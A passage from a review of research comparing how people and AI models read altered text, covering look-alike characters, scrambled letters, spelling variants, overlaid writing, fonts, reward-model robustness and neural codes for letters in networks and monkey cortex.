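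A simple repair supports that explanation. The researchers replaced each unusual character with the ordinary letter it most resembled, much as the Unicode skeleton procedure does. When they ran the same systems on the repaired text, performance returned almost to normal for the accents. The systems could still do their tasks and had lacked only the link between the altered characters and the ordinary ones.

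A program that labels parts of speech had to learn to use pictures of the characters before they helped. Adding the pictures alone made it perform slightly worse. When half the characters had been altered, training on altered text raised its relative score by about 12 points, and combining that training with the pictures raised it by about 20.

### People and models on the same task

Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?*, asked both people and models to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. In 12 Indian languages, they replaced letters with ones that look similar, with ones that sound similar, or at random. Three native speakers of Hindi and three of Bengali judged 50 sentences for each kind of change, listening to recordings for the similar-sounding replacements.

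| Replacement letters | Hindi speakers | Bengali speakers | IndicBERT, average across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | 98% → 86% | 94% → 80% | 94% → 46% |
| Similar sound | 94% → 90% | 91% → 82% | 94% → 28% |
| Random | 94% → 86% | 98% → 68% | 94% → 19% |

The look-alikes here are different letters of the same script, so a careful reader can see the change. People's accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points, which means the changes were only partly human-invariant. Still, the accuracy of IndicBERT, a language model for Indian languages, fell far more than people's did.

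The design favoured the people, though, because nobody searched for changes that would mislead them. A program found the words that most influenced the model's answer, tried replacing one letter in each, and kept a replacement that changed the answer if it found one. The program also had more random letters to try than similar ones, which, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, helps to explain why random replacements did the most damage to the model. A fairer comparison would select changes without using either the model's or the people's answers.

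### Restoring text with recent models

IndicBERT and the systems of 2019 are small by current standards, and larger models can often restore altered text that these smaller models failed on. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of tasks that depend on individual characters. The models had to recover the original text from prompts containing look-alike substitutions of the kind people use to get past filters.

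Hou and colleagues scored the results by exact match, which requires every character to be right, and by similarity, which gives partial credit. To calculate similarity, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to correct the answer by the length of the answer or the correct text, whichever is longer, and subtracted the result from 1. The last column gives the average number of tokens the models produced, including any written reasoning.

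| Model | Exact match | Similarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.99 | 7,694 |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 0.95 | 328 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.93 | 10,151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 0.92 | 1,366 |
| o4-mini, more reasoning | 47% | 0.97 | 3,325 |
| o4-mini, less reasoning | 20% | 0.94 | 619 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 12% | 0.94 | 12,672 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0% | 0.57 | 12,614 |

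GPT-5, from 2025, restored more than nine in ten texts perfectly. Eger and colleagues scored people with the same kind of partial credit, and people reached 0.93 on the most heavily altered sentences. All but the smallest model in the table came at least close to that score. The texts and alterations differed, and Hou and colleagues tested no people, so we can't conclude that the models restore text as well as people do. Still, the results suggest that the enormous gap found in 2019 is out of date.

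The two scores can rank models differently. With more reasoning, o4-mini had fewer exact matches than GPT-4 but higher similarity. The averages imply that GPT-4's failed answers had an average similarity of about 0.76 to the original, compared with about 0.94 for o4-mini's. So o4-mini made mistakes in more texts, but its mistakes were smaller. Small mistakes matter less in a test of concepts, provided they leave the meaning intact.

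Restoring text also seems to draw on something other than skill with letters. In another of the benchmark's tasks, models read a record of someone's typing, including backspaces, and had to work out the final text. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0% on this task, although they restored most of the altered prompts. The version of o4-mini with less reasoning scored 95% on the typing task but only 20% on restoration. A likely explanation is that a model can often guess an altered word from its knowledge of English, but that knowledge doesn't help much with tracking backspaces.

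### When a familiar problem hides a change

A model that can guess the original text from what it knows may do so even when it should be reading the text it was given. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered a well-known textbook question after the researchers had altered nearly all its characters, which made it hard even for people to read. The models recognised the question but many people could not, so an alteration this heavy is no longer human-invariant.

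The original question was whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is always irrational, which it is. The researchers then deleted the first "rational", keeping the text in ordinary characters, so that the question covered any nonzero number. The answer is then no, since √2 × √2 = 2. The models nevertheless put the missing word back and proved the textbook statement. This is excessive invariance, because the models treated two questions with different answers as the same. Some students might also miss the deletion, but the researchers didn't test any.

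Researchers also replaced digits in familiar problems with unusual characters. In a classic puzzle that starts with an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that people would read as a 6, and Gemini still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. In another problem, ChatGPT had to add up a series of fractions. When the researchers replaced every numerator with unusual versions of the digit 7, ChatGPT read them all as π and did the rest of the algebra correctly. When they replaced only one numerator, it read the symbol as a 1 and solved the standard textbook series. The smaller change did more harm, presumably because the problem still looked so familiar.

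Repeating the jug puzzle with an ordinary 6 would help to separate the possible causes. If the model then solved the puzzle for 6 gallons, the strange character had caused the error. If it still assumed 8 gallons, it was relying on memory instead of the question. The study doesn't show how common either failure is, because the researchers kept changing each of their 69 questions until the models got it wrong. That took an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, with a maximum of 12.

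A perturbation test should avoid famous problems or include versions of them with different correct answers. Otherwise a model can appear to read the altered text when it has only recognised where the text came from.

### Jumbled letters and the help of context

People use both the letters and the surrounding words to read jumbled text, though jumbling slows them down. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rely on the letters or the surrounding words. They used three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and 7,556 passages that each contained a scrambled word of at least ten letters, such as "relatinioshp". They varied how many of the inner letters they scrambled and how many of the other words they blanked out, with five levels of each.

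Their measure compares the model's internal state after it processes the scrambled word with its state for the intact word. A score of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The score came close to 1 by the model's final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were out of place, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out the rest of the passage made almost no difference in either case. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on word form, while people turn to context when the letters are too scrambled.

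The evidence about the models is fairly clear, but the evidence that people differ from them is weaker because it comes from earlier research, not from people reading the same passages. The test words were also long. Few other English words have the letters of "relationship", so people might not need much context to recognize it either. Context would matter more for short words such as "form" and "from", which have the same letters. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the words after "relatinioshp" could not affect the state that the researchers measured, whereas a person can look ahead. Testing the models' answers as well would be useful, since a model could combine the word with its context later in the text.

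Few English words need context to be identified when their inner letters are scrambled. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) put each word's inner letters into alphabetical order, left the first and last in place, and counted how many words became identical to another. "Form" and "from" become the same string, as do "could" and "cloud". Among 1,094,782 distinct word forms in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, only 1,372 (about 0.12%) matched another word.

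That percentage understates the problem, because some of these words are very common. They occurred an average of 1,828 times each, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. About one word in 40 would therefore be ambiguous.

Even so, a model can usually identify the original word from the words around it. Sperduti and Moreo removed each ambiguous word from its sentence and checked which candidate BERT, a language model from 2018, rated most likely. It chose the original word 96.6% of the time. Word frequency may explain part of this success, since always guessing "from" over "form" would usually be right. BERT did poorly on some rarer pairs, choosing correctly in only 39% of the sentences where the original word was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre". The task was also easier than reading a fully jumbled page, because the other words in each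 sentence were intact.

### Robustness without reading like a person

Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. They left the text unchanged for the first model. For the second, they sorted the inner letters of every word of four or more letters alphabetically, and for the third, they sorted all the letters of those words. They compared the three models on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

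| Training text | Average GLUE score after 500,000 steps | After 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.712 | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With four times the training, the model trained on words with sorted inner letters almost caught up with the one trained on ordinary text, though the ordinary model might also have improved with more training. The remaining weakness was grammar. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the ordinary model scored 0.195 after 500,000 steps, and the other two models scored 0.106 and 0.072.

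Sperduti and Moreo reject this as evidence that a model can learn to read jumbled words as people do. The sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", so the model never has to recognise several jumbled versions of one word. It learns that "pelope" occurs where "people" would, as it would learn any other consistent spelling, and it can do this without detecting that the two strings have the same letters.

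A small program could make this model pass a test of jumbled words by sorting the inner letters of each word the user types before the model receives it. Every jumbled version of "people" would then reach the model as "pelope". The model's answers would be invariant to the jumbling, and they would be good, because few English words become identical when their inner letters are sorted. But the system would process "probelm" exactly as it processes "problem", so it would have none of the difficulty that people have with jumbled text.

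Two controls could distinguish a model that reads as people do from a system that ignores the order of a word's inner letters. The first is to present "form" and "from" without context, since people can tell them apart and the system cannot. The second is to compare jumbled words that keep their first and last letters. People find some of these much harder than others, but all are equally easy for the system. A model that reads as people do should make more errors, or give less confident answers, on the words that people find hard.

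### Judging answers after harmless changes

Misreading text matters more in a reward model, which gives answers numerical scores in place of human ratings, because developers use those scores to train language models. If a change to the text doesn't affect which of two answers people prefer, it shouldn't affect which one the reward model scores higher.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers to a prompt, one better than the other. They altered the prompts and answers in 28 ways and counted how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models after three of the changes. For the typos, a program replaced one letter in 30% of words with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard.

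| Reward model | Original text | Look-alike characters | Paraphrase | Keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 92% | 59% | 82% | 90% |
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 91% | 59% | 75% | 87% |
| InternLM2 20B | 88% | 53% | 80% | 82% |
| URM 8B | 85% | 60% | 73% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | 83% | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| QRM 8B | 75% | 55% | 65% | 81% |

The look-alike characters lowered these models' scores the most in every row, by between 20 and 35 points, though people would hardly notice them. Typos, which people do notice, usually lowered scores much less. This is roughly the reverse of the human order of difficulty, probably because typos are common in the text that models learn from, while words with stray Cyrillic letters are rare. However, Wu and colleagues didn't match the changes for size, so some of the difference may come from how many letters each change affected.

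The typos improved QRM's accuracy by six points. This is also a failure of invariance, because the model's judgements changed even though the typos added no information about which answer was better. If a typo corrects ten judgements in a hundred and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the judgements have flipped. Wu and colleagues also found that some perturbations with little effect on accuracy still changed the scores a great deal. A perturbation test should therefore count how often individual judgements change.

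Results from the paraphrases are harder to interpret because another language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote them, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. A clumsy paraphrase can make the better answer worse, and a person might then change their mind too.

### Training a model to ignore rewording

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more consistent. They trained it on answers that people had scored, together with a paraphrase of each answer, and minimised the average of

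(R(y) − s)² + α × (R(y) − R(y′))²

where R is the model's score, s is the human score, y is the original answer and y′ is its paraphrase. The first part penalises the model for disagreeing with people, and the second for scoring the two wordings differently. The researchers set α, the weight on the second part, to 10.

For ordinary conversations, altering the text lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, down from 15.3. The drop shrank partly because accuracy on the original text fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, but also because accuracy on the altered text rose from 78.3% to 82.6%.

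The training used only paraphrases, but it also reduced the average drop for the other kinds of change from 15.9 points to 8.3. A lookup table couldn't generalise in this way. The generalisation was incomplete, though, as the new model still lost 15.8 points on coding and mathematics questions, compared with 20.7 before.

The reward models may have failed because they misread the altered text, or because they read it correctly but judged it differently. To find out which, researchers could ask the language model underlying a reward model to restore the same passages. If it restored them well, the error would lie in the scoring; otherwise, the reward model may have lacked the information it needed to score the answers properly.

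### British and American spelling

People can see the u in "colour" but disregard it when asked what the word means. When writing, they have a reason to consider the spelling, because a text that uses "labour" should usually also use "organisation" rather than "organization". A good language model would give the same information whichever spelling a question uses, and would keep to one spelling convention when it continues a text.

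Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, studied how consistently two older models, T5 and GPT-2, follow British or American spelling. They gave T5 sentences such as "My preferred words are flavour, ..., and tree" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "harbour" and "harbor" in the gap. They used about 16,000 pairs of words and several versions of the sentence.

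After an American spelling, T5 gave the American version of the next word an average probability of 0.86. After a British spelling, it gave the British version 0.61. When ten neutral words separated the two words, these figures fell to 0.83 and 0.52, so T5 had almost no preference for British spelling after a British word. At that distance in T5's training text, when the first spelling was British, the second was also British 73% of the time, so T5 was less consistent than its training text.

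The imbalance between the two conventions also plausibly comes from the training text, where pairs of American spellings outnumbered pairs of British ones by about five to one. T5 seems to have learned patterns for particular words more than a general rule, because its tendency toward consistent spelling didn't carry over reliably to invented words with British or American endings. GPT-2 had similar limitations.

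These results concern how the models write and don't show whether a change of spelling alters what a model tells its user. Nielsen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Nguyen and Grieve that comes closer to answering that question. It examined the lists of numbers that simpler language systems use to represent words, and found that the lists for British and American spellings of a word were relatively similar, compared with those for other variants such as informal misspellings. This suggests that the systems treated the two spellings as near-equivalents, though it does not show how spelling affects their answers to questions.

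To test answers, researchers could swap the spellings in a question and compare the content of the replies, ignoring how the replies are spelled. They would need to avoid questions where the spelling could reasonably affect the answer. If someone asks about the penalty for driving without a "licence", the spelling suggests that the writer may not be American, and a human adviser might also consider that when deciding which country's law to describe. A question about the boiling point of water would avoid this problem.

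### The same symptoms in different words

A changed answer to a medical question could hurt someone. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four language models with 36 medical students on 800 descriptions of patients. For each description, they asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in to see someone, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource. Some alterations swapped or removed the patient's gender, some added hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe", and some added exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really". None added typos. The researchers excluded conditions specific to one sex.

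They concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. The measure behind this is mutual information, which tells how much the answer to the original description reveals about the answer to the altered one. For answers a and b, it is

I = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. The students had significantly higher values, which Gourabathina and colleagues take to mean more stable decisions.

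Mutual information can mislead here because it also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model says "no" to all 100 patients, before and after the change. Its mutual information is 0 because its answers don't vary, even though the change had no effect on them. A student who says "yes" to half the patients and changes 10 of the 100 answers, five in each direction, has a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. The models in the study almost never recommended that patients manage at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so some of the difference between models and students may come from these lopsided answers. The share of answers that changed would be a safer measure of invariance.

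No student saw two versions of the same case, so a different answer to the altered version could reflect disagreement between students rather than the alteration. This would have made the students look less stable than they were. The best design would give each student both versions, far enough apart in time that they no longer remember the first one clearly.

Some of these changes arguably should also affect the answer. A patient who "maybe" has chest pain gives a doctor less definite information than one who has it, and a patient's sex can affect how likely a disease is even when both sexes get it. The students' answers are the appropriate guide to whether a change should matter, but the students agreed with one another only moderately.

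The pattern reversed when GPT-4 rewrote case descriptions as conversations between a doctor and a patient, or as summaries of those conversations. The students then recommended fewer resources and more care at home, while the models' decisions changed little. Gourabathina and colleagues note that these formats may hide or play down clinical details. If they did, the students were responding to a real change in the evidence, and the models were excessively invariant. If the rewrites preserved all the details, the students were swayed by presentation. A doctor could settle this for each case by listing the clinical facts in both versions and checking whether any were missing from the rewrite.

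## Altered writing given to models as images

A text model may misread "hаrdware" spelled with a Cyrillic а because it has no information about what the letter looks like. This explanation is weaker for a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and so receives the same shapes a human reader sees. If it still can't read words that people can, the cause must be in how it processes the image or how it uses the letters afterwards.

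### Words cut up and overlaid

In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models two kinds of altered writing. They cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in two and joined pieces of different characters into new shapes. They also split 100 eight-letter English words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, the first in red and the second in green, so "hardware" became a red "hard" overlapping a green "ware".

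Ten readers scored 100% on both tasks. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right, and GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at 20%.

A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident, but the design makes it hard to interpret. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with as many as a quarter of all readers having trouble, and those might well include people with red-green colour blindness. The perfect score also hides any differences in difficulty between words. Across models and prompts, the recognition rate ranged from 0% for "hardware" to 56% for "keyboard". Zhang and colleagues attribute this range to the models because people reported no meaningful difference between the words. But readers can be slower on one word than another without making mistakes or noticing the delay, so timing them would have been a better check.

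The prompts put the models at a disadvantage too. Every English prompt ended by asking for "no explanation or thinking", which discourages a model from working out a puzzle step by step. The more detailed English prompt said that "each half has been diagonally fused together", although nothing in the picture was diagonal, and neither prompt mentioned the colours. (The models still did better with the detailed prompt, perhaps because it told them to look for a single eight-letter word.)

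Asking for the red letters and then the green ones would have helped. A model that answered "hard" and "ware" would have separated the layers and failed only to join the two parts into one word, which is a much smaller failing than not being able to read overlapping letters.

### Two texts in one picture

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the models of 2026. The closest follow-up is *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, which used 300 images that each contain two overlapping phrases, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In one image, for example, "SORRY ROBOT" is outlined on top of a shaded "HAPPY HUMAN". This time one of the two prompts described the picture correctly and told the model to read the outlines, then ignore them and read the shading as if the image were blurred. The table gives the share of phrases transcribed exactly by people and by models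 given that prompt.

| | Outlines, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Outlines, 64 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six models | 94–99.7% | 0–1% | 0% | 95–100% |

At full size, none of the six models (including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) could read more than 1% of the shaded phrases. Sometimes a model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with plausible ones. More often it produced an unrelated phrase, apparently because the prompt had asked for a second text. So a misleading prompt can't fully explain why models fail on overlaid writing.

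The right-hand column matters most for a test of concepts. Shrinking the image removes the outlines, and the same models then read the shaded phrases about as well as people do. This shows that they can recognise blurry letters and know the words, but couldn't ignore the sharp outlines in the original image. People can squint or step back from the screen, and a model that could shrink the image itself would probably pass the test.

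The human scores may be a little too high because the readers saw the pictures at both sizes, and anyone who saw the small version first would already know the text formed by the shading.

### When people can't read it either

This kind of test depends on people being able to read the altered text. *AIRRI* (Salaun, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three text-recognition programs read nine university assignments after changes including wider spacing, uneven opacity and stripes across the page. Character error rates rose from 2% to 100% for Tesseract, from 7% to 56% for EasyOCR and from 31% to 48% for GOT-OCR2, the most modern of the three.

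Their evidence about people comes only from interviews with four experts on typography, design and cognitive psychology. All four found vertical stripes readable and diagonal stripes unreadable. The main test used stripes tilted by 25 degrees, so the programs may have failed on pages that many people couldn't read either. Of the three image effects that the researchers tried separately, stripes did the most damage, adding an average of 36 percentage points to the character error rate. Uneven opacity, which the experts considered acceptable at a medium setting, added 6. Until someone measures how well people read these pages, the results are weak evidence of a difference between people and machines.

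They also gave the programs' garbled output to ChatGPT and asked it to do the assignments. ChatGPT earned 78% of the available marks from EasyOCR's transcripts, which had a word error rate of 97%, and 94% from transcripts of the clean pages. There were only nine assignments, but the result agrees with the restoration tests on altered text, which showed that a language model can often recover the sense of a passage from badly damaged words.

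### Correcting what is printed

The same skill causes errors when the task is to copy the text exactly. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 pictures of signs, labels and other objects, each with one unusually spelled word, such as "ieopard" on the sign for a leopard. A red box marked the word, and the prompt asked for only the text inside the box. They counted an answer as a rewriting if the model gave the conventional spelling instead of the printed one.

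All 15 models did this on clear images. The rates ran from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash to 59% for InternVL3-38B, with an average of 26%, and depended heavily on the kind of change. (Cheng and colleagues give "ieopard", "dolphiin" and "uher" as examples. The others in the table are invented.)

| Change | Example | Images | Rewritten | Copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of similar shape | ieopard | 151 | 42% | 53% |
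| Letter split or merged | lernon | 26 | 39% | 50% |
| Letter doubled | dolphiin | 149 | 33% | 61% |
| Digit or symbol for a letter | r0bin | 61 | 28% | 67% |
| Letter deleted | uher | 172 | 18% | 77% |
| Letter inserted | violkin | 36 | 18% | 77% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | gutiar | 141 | 16% | 75% |
| Other letter substituted | pizka | 45 | 12% | 80% |

The instruction was to copy, so the model shows excessive invariance when it returns "leopard" for two strings that a careful reader can tell apart. The same answer would have been correct if the instruction had been to name the animal.

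Cheng and colleagues tested no people, but people would probably make some of these mistakes too, because the models were most likely to rewrite the changes that are hardest to see. They rewrote 60% of the words when the change was between a lowercase l and a lowercase i, and a person copying a sign in a hurry might miss many of those. A doubled letter is easier to spot, so the 33% rate there is better evidence that models and people differ, but only a comparison with people could show whether they do. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help check that the words were legible, which doesn't replace testing human readers.

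### Could the models see the letters?

A model might rewrite "ieopard" because it misread the first letter, or because it read the letter correctly and then preferred a real word. To separate these, Cheng and colleagues changed everything except the word. They painted the rest of the picture grey in one version, blurred the word in another, and combined the two in a third. These are the rewriting rates for the four models they tested in all conditions:

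| Model | Clear word, full scene | Blurred word, full scene | Clear word, grey surround | Blurred word, grey surround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 18% | 2% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 23% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 45% | 11% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44% | 51% | 24% | 26% |

When the scene was removed, the models rewrote clear words 7 to 20 percentage points less often, and most of the answers that were no longer rewritten were correct copies. The word's pixels were the same with and without the scene, so in those cases the models could read the letters, and the leopard in the picture had led them to give the usual spelling.

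This resembles Norris's account of human reading, in which a reader weighs the evidence of the letters against how likely each word is. Models rewrote more words when the text was blurred, which weakens the evidence, and when the scene matched the usual word, which makes that word more likely. Word knowledge had a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues used a small language model to estimate how much more likely each conventional spelling was than the printed one. Models rewrote 20% of the words in the fifth of images where this difference was smallest and 38% in the fifth where it was largest. A reader should weigh the evidence this way to work out what a sign means, but should give the scene almost no weight when asked to copy the sign letter by letter. The models don't adjust enough for the copying task.

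The grey surround is an imperfect control. Cheng and colleagues also made 150 pairs of images, each pair showing the same word in two scenes. Two Qwen models rewrote these words more often on a grey surround than in either scene. Across 11 models, the average rewriting rate was 11% when the scene suggested the usual word and 7% when it presented the string as something like a serial number, so context still had an effect, though a smaller one.

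Letting models reason at length doesn't solve the problem. At two of three sizes, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL rewrote far more often than the non-reasoning version. At the smallest size, the rates were 38% and 19%. In one case, the reasoning included the printed string "uher", questioned it and settled on "usher". Training helped more. After training on 300 pairs of clear and blurred images, another small Qwen model copied 84% of clear words correctly, up from 66%. Because it improved this much from so few examples, the model probably already had most of the visual ability and needed to learn when to rely on it.

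Models rewrite altered text in documents as well as on street signs. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested 15 systems on altered documents in English, Chinese and Korean. General-purpose vision-language models deteriorated most, followed by models specialised in text recognition, while traditional text-recognition programs hardly rewrote at all. Altering about 5% of the characters also increased errors in the untouched text, by as much as 7.3 times. The traditional programs copied most accurately even though they encode the least about what words mean, so accurate copying is not evidence that a system has the concepts behind the words.

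Models specialised for reading scene text can also rely on familiar letter sequences. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) found that one such model, PARSeq, was 7.6 percentage points less accurate on rare words when their three-letter sequences were also rare. For common words, the difference was only 0.1 points. In the human search experiments by Agrawal, Hari and Arun, by contrast, a letter code with no information about which letter pairs are common worked equally well for common and rare pairs. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but rare words made of rare letter sequences would be a good test for a mismatch between people and models.

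### Changing only the typeface

Changes of typeface are the most familiar changes that people ignore, and they led Hofstadter to ask what all A's have in common. There is surprisingly little evidence from experiments that give image models the same words in different fonts.

*ColorBlindnessEval* (2025) tested models on images of numbers on dotted plates like those opticians use, and on clear versions of the same images. On the clear images, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL answered 97.2% correctly when the font was Arial and 70.4% when it was DejaVu Sans. Both are plain sans-serif fonts that few people would have trouble reading. A smaller version of the model scored 95.2% in DejaVu Sans and a much larger one 87.6%, so accuracy in that font doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. One suggested explanation is that the font changes how the colours are arranged in the image.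 The result shows that a model's tolerance of fonts needs checking, but these models are old and current ones may not have the same weakness.

Researchers have more often asked models to name the typeface, which corresponds to the rows of Hofstadter's grid. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash identified 80.8% of font families correctly, while most openly available models identified between 35% and 50%. Some models answered "Arial" or "Times New Roman" regardless of the image, and others seemed to read the text rather than identify its font. *Texture or Semantics?* (2025) tested ten earlier models on 15 fonts and found that each did well on one or two and badly on most of the rest. The larger of two Llama models recognised the script font Pacifico 23 times in the easy version of the test, and the smaller one never did.

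The figures from *ColorBlindnessEval* suggest that fonts can affect a model's answers even if the model is poor at naming them. Naming a font also requires knowing what it is called. Many people can see that two signs are in different fonts without being able to name either font, so asking a model whether two words are in the same font would be a better test of what it sees.

### Drawing the text instead of encoding it

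The keyword system of Arigala and colleagues offers the cleanest comparison between giving a model text as character codes and giving it as images. Both versions of the system learned from the same recordings and keywords, so a difference in training data can't explain why the image version was much more resistant to look-alike characters.

The drawings needn't be detailed. Each is only 16 by 16 pixels, and in the smallest version of the system, using 8 by 8 drawings instead raised the error rate on ordinary text only from 12.1% to 12.3%.

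The advantage was smaller when digits replaced letters. On the easier test, the error rate was 13.1% with codes and 9.3% with drawings. People cope well with digits like these, which Kinoshita and colleagues attribute to the reader's expectation that a word contains only letters. A drawing captures the resemblance between 4 and A but not that expectation. The system also drew everything in one font, so these results don't show how it would handle a change of typeface.

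### Networks that learned to read words

Large models learn from so much data that it is hard to explain their similarities to people. Small networks trained to recognise printed words are easier to analyse. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, started with a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 object categories. They then trained it on the photographs together with images of 1,000 words, which varied in size, position and case. The training labels identified each word but not its letters.

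The training images used Arial and Times New Roman, and the test images used Comic Sans, Courier and Calibri. The network still identified 87.5% of English words and 88.2% of French ones correctly. Training on two fonts had given it a good deal of font invariance, at least for words it had already learned.

To find out how, Agrawal and Dehaene examined the French network's units, the simple elements that make up each layer. For each unit, they found the letter that drew the strongest response and placed it among letters that drew weak responses, in strings such as "xoxx". They then moved the string across the image and the letter within the string. A unit tied to a place in the image responds whenever the letter lands there. A unit that codes order responds only when the letter is, say, first in the string, wherever the string appears.

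In the first layer, every word-selective unit with a clear pattern was tied to a place in the image. In the last layer before the output, 83% coded a letter's position counted from the left or right edge of the word. Some of the others responded to their letter wherever it appeared, so they help show which letters are present but can't distinguish "form" from "from".

The network determines the order of letters using units that respond to a letter next to a blank space, which Agrawal and Dehaene call space bigrams. They found these units by putting spaces between the letters. The table shows how three kinds of unit that prefer "o" would respond.

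| String | Letter unit | Space bigram: blank, then "o" | First-letter unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxxx | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| xoxx | Responds | Silent | Silent |
| x o x | Responds | Responds | Silent |

Later units combine many space bigrams and letter detectors, and so respond to a letter's place in the whole word. Detectors of a given letter excite the unit for that letter in the middle of a word, while the space bigrams inhibit it, so the unit stays inactive when the letter is at an edge.

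This arrangement locates the first and last letters precisely and the middle ones only roughly. Human readers show a similar pattern: "probelm" slows them down much less than "rpoblem". The network had no data about people's errors, so it seems to have developed this human-like weakness by itself. But people's tolerance of swapped letters changes with the task, and Agrawal and Dehaene acknowledge that a network trained only to categorise words can't reproduce this. The network also has no information about what the words mean.

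### Letters and distortions in the monkey brain

A system that reads distorted text could discard the distortion early or keep track of the letter and the distortion separately. Katti and Arun (2022), in *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding*, looked for this separate tracking in two monkeys. They recorded from 139 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, while the monkeys looked at letters and strings with distortions like those in CAPTCHAs. (Distorted words of this kind also prime human readers.) The monkeys had learned to keep their eyes on the images but not to tell the letters apart.

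Katti and Arun found that two simple rules described the responses well. The first covers a single letter i at position j with distortion k:

response = S(i) × P(j) × D(k)

where S, P and D are the neuron's preferences for shapes, positions and distortions. Suppose a neuron responds 10 to "a" and 4 to "d", and a distortion halves its responses. It now responds 5 and 2, so it still prefers "a" by the same ratio. By the second rule, the response to a string is a weighted sum of the responses to its letters.

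The paper's title claims more than the neural recordings support. A simple classifier identified the character at each position from the recorded activity 29% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Decoding was near-perfect only with 1,000 simulated neurons that the researchers had built to follow the two rules. The simulation shows that such a code would be enough to solve the puzzles, but not that a monkey's brain solves them. The evidence for multiplying rather than adding is also weak for individual neurons. Even among the most reliable ones, the product model's predictions correlated with the responses at 0.48 and the sum model's at 0.47. Katti and Arun reply that small differences add up across a population, since letters were about 25% easier to decode from the product model's predictions.

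The same two rules held in four artificial networks, three trained to read text in images and one trained only to recognise objects. The rules fitted the reading networks better. The network trained on whole words was the best at identifying individual characters, at 95%, while the object network reached 74% without any training on letters.

A code like this changes with the font or distortion but still preserves the letter. So if changing the font alters a model's internal activity, researchers should check whether they can still read the letter from that activity in the same way before concluding that the model lacks font invariance.

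### Does a shared task produce a shared code?

Much of the code seems to come from general vision, and reading seems to make use of it. The monkeys had the code without learning to read, which is a problem for the explanation that learning to read produces similar codes because reading requires them. The object network also followed the same rules, though less closely.

In *General object-based features account for letter perception*, Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly. They measured which letters look alike to people by timing 222 volunteers as they searched for an odd letter among five copies of another, in 20 fonts. Another 517 volunteers decided whether a letter was, for example, an "a". The researchers then compared the results with two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and the other trained only to name the 26 letters.

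The object network matched people better than the letter network did in all of the middle and later layers, in both experiments. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a shared task produced shared representations. In the search experiment, the later layers of the letter network had little or no relation to people's judgements, even though the network named 95% of letters correctly. Giving the object network extra training on letters didn't improve its match with people.

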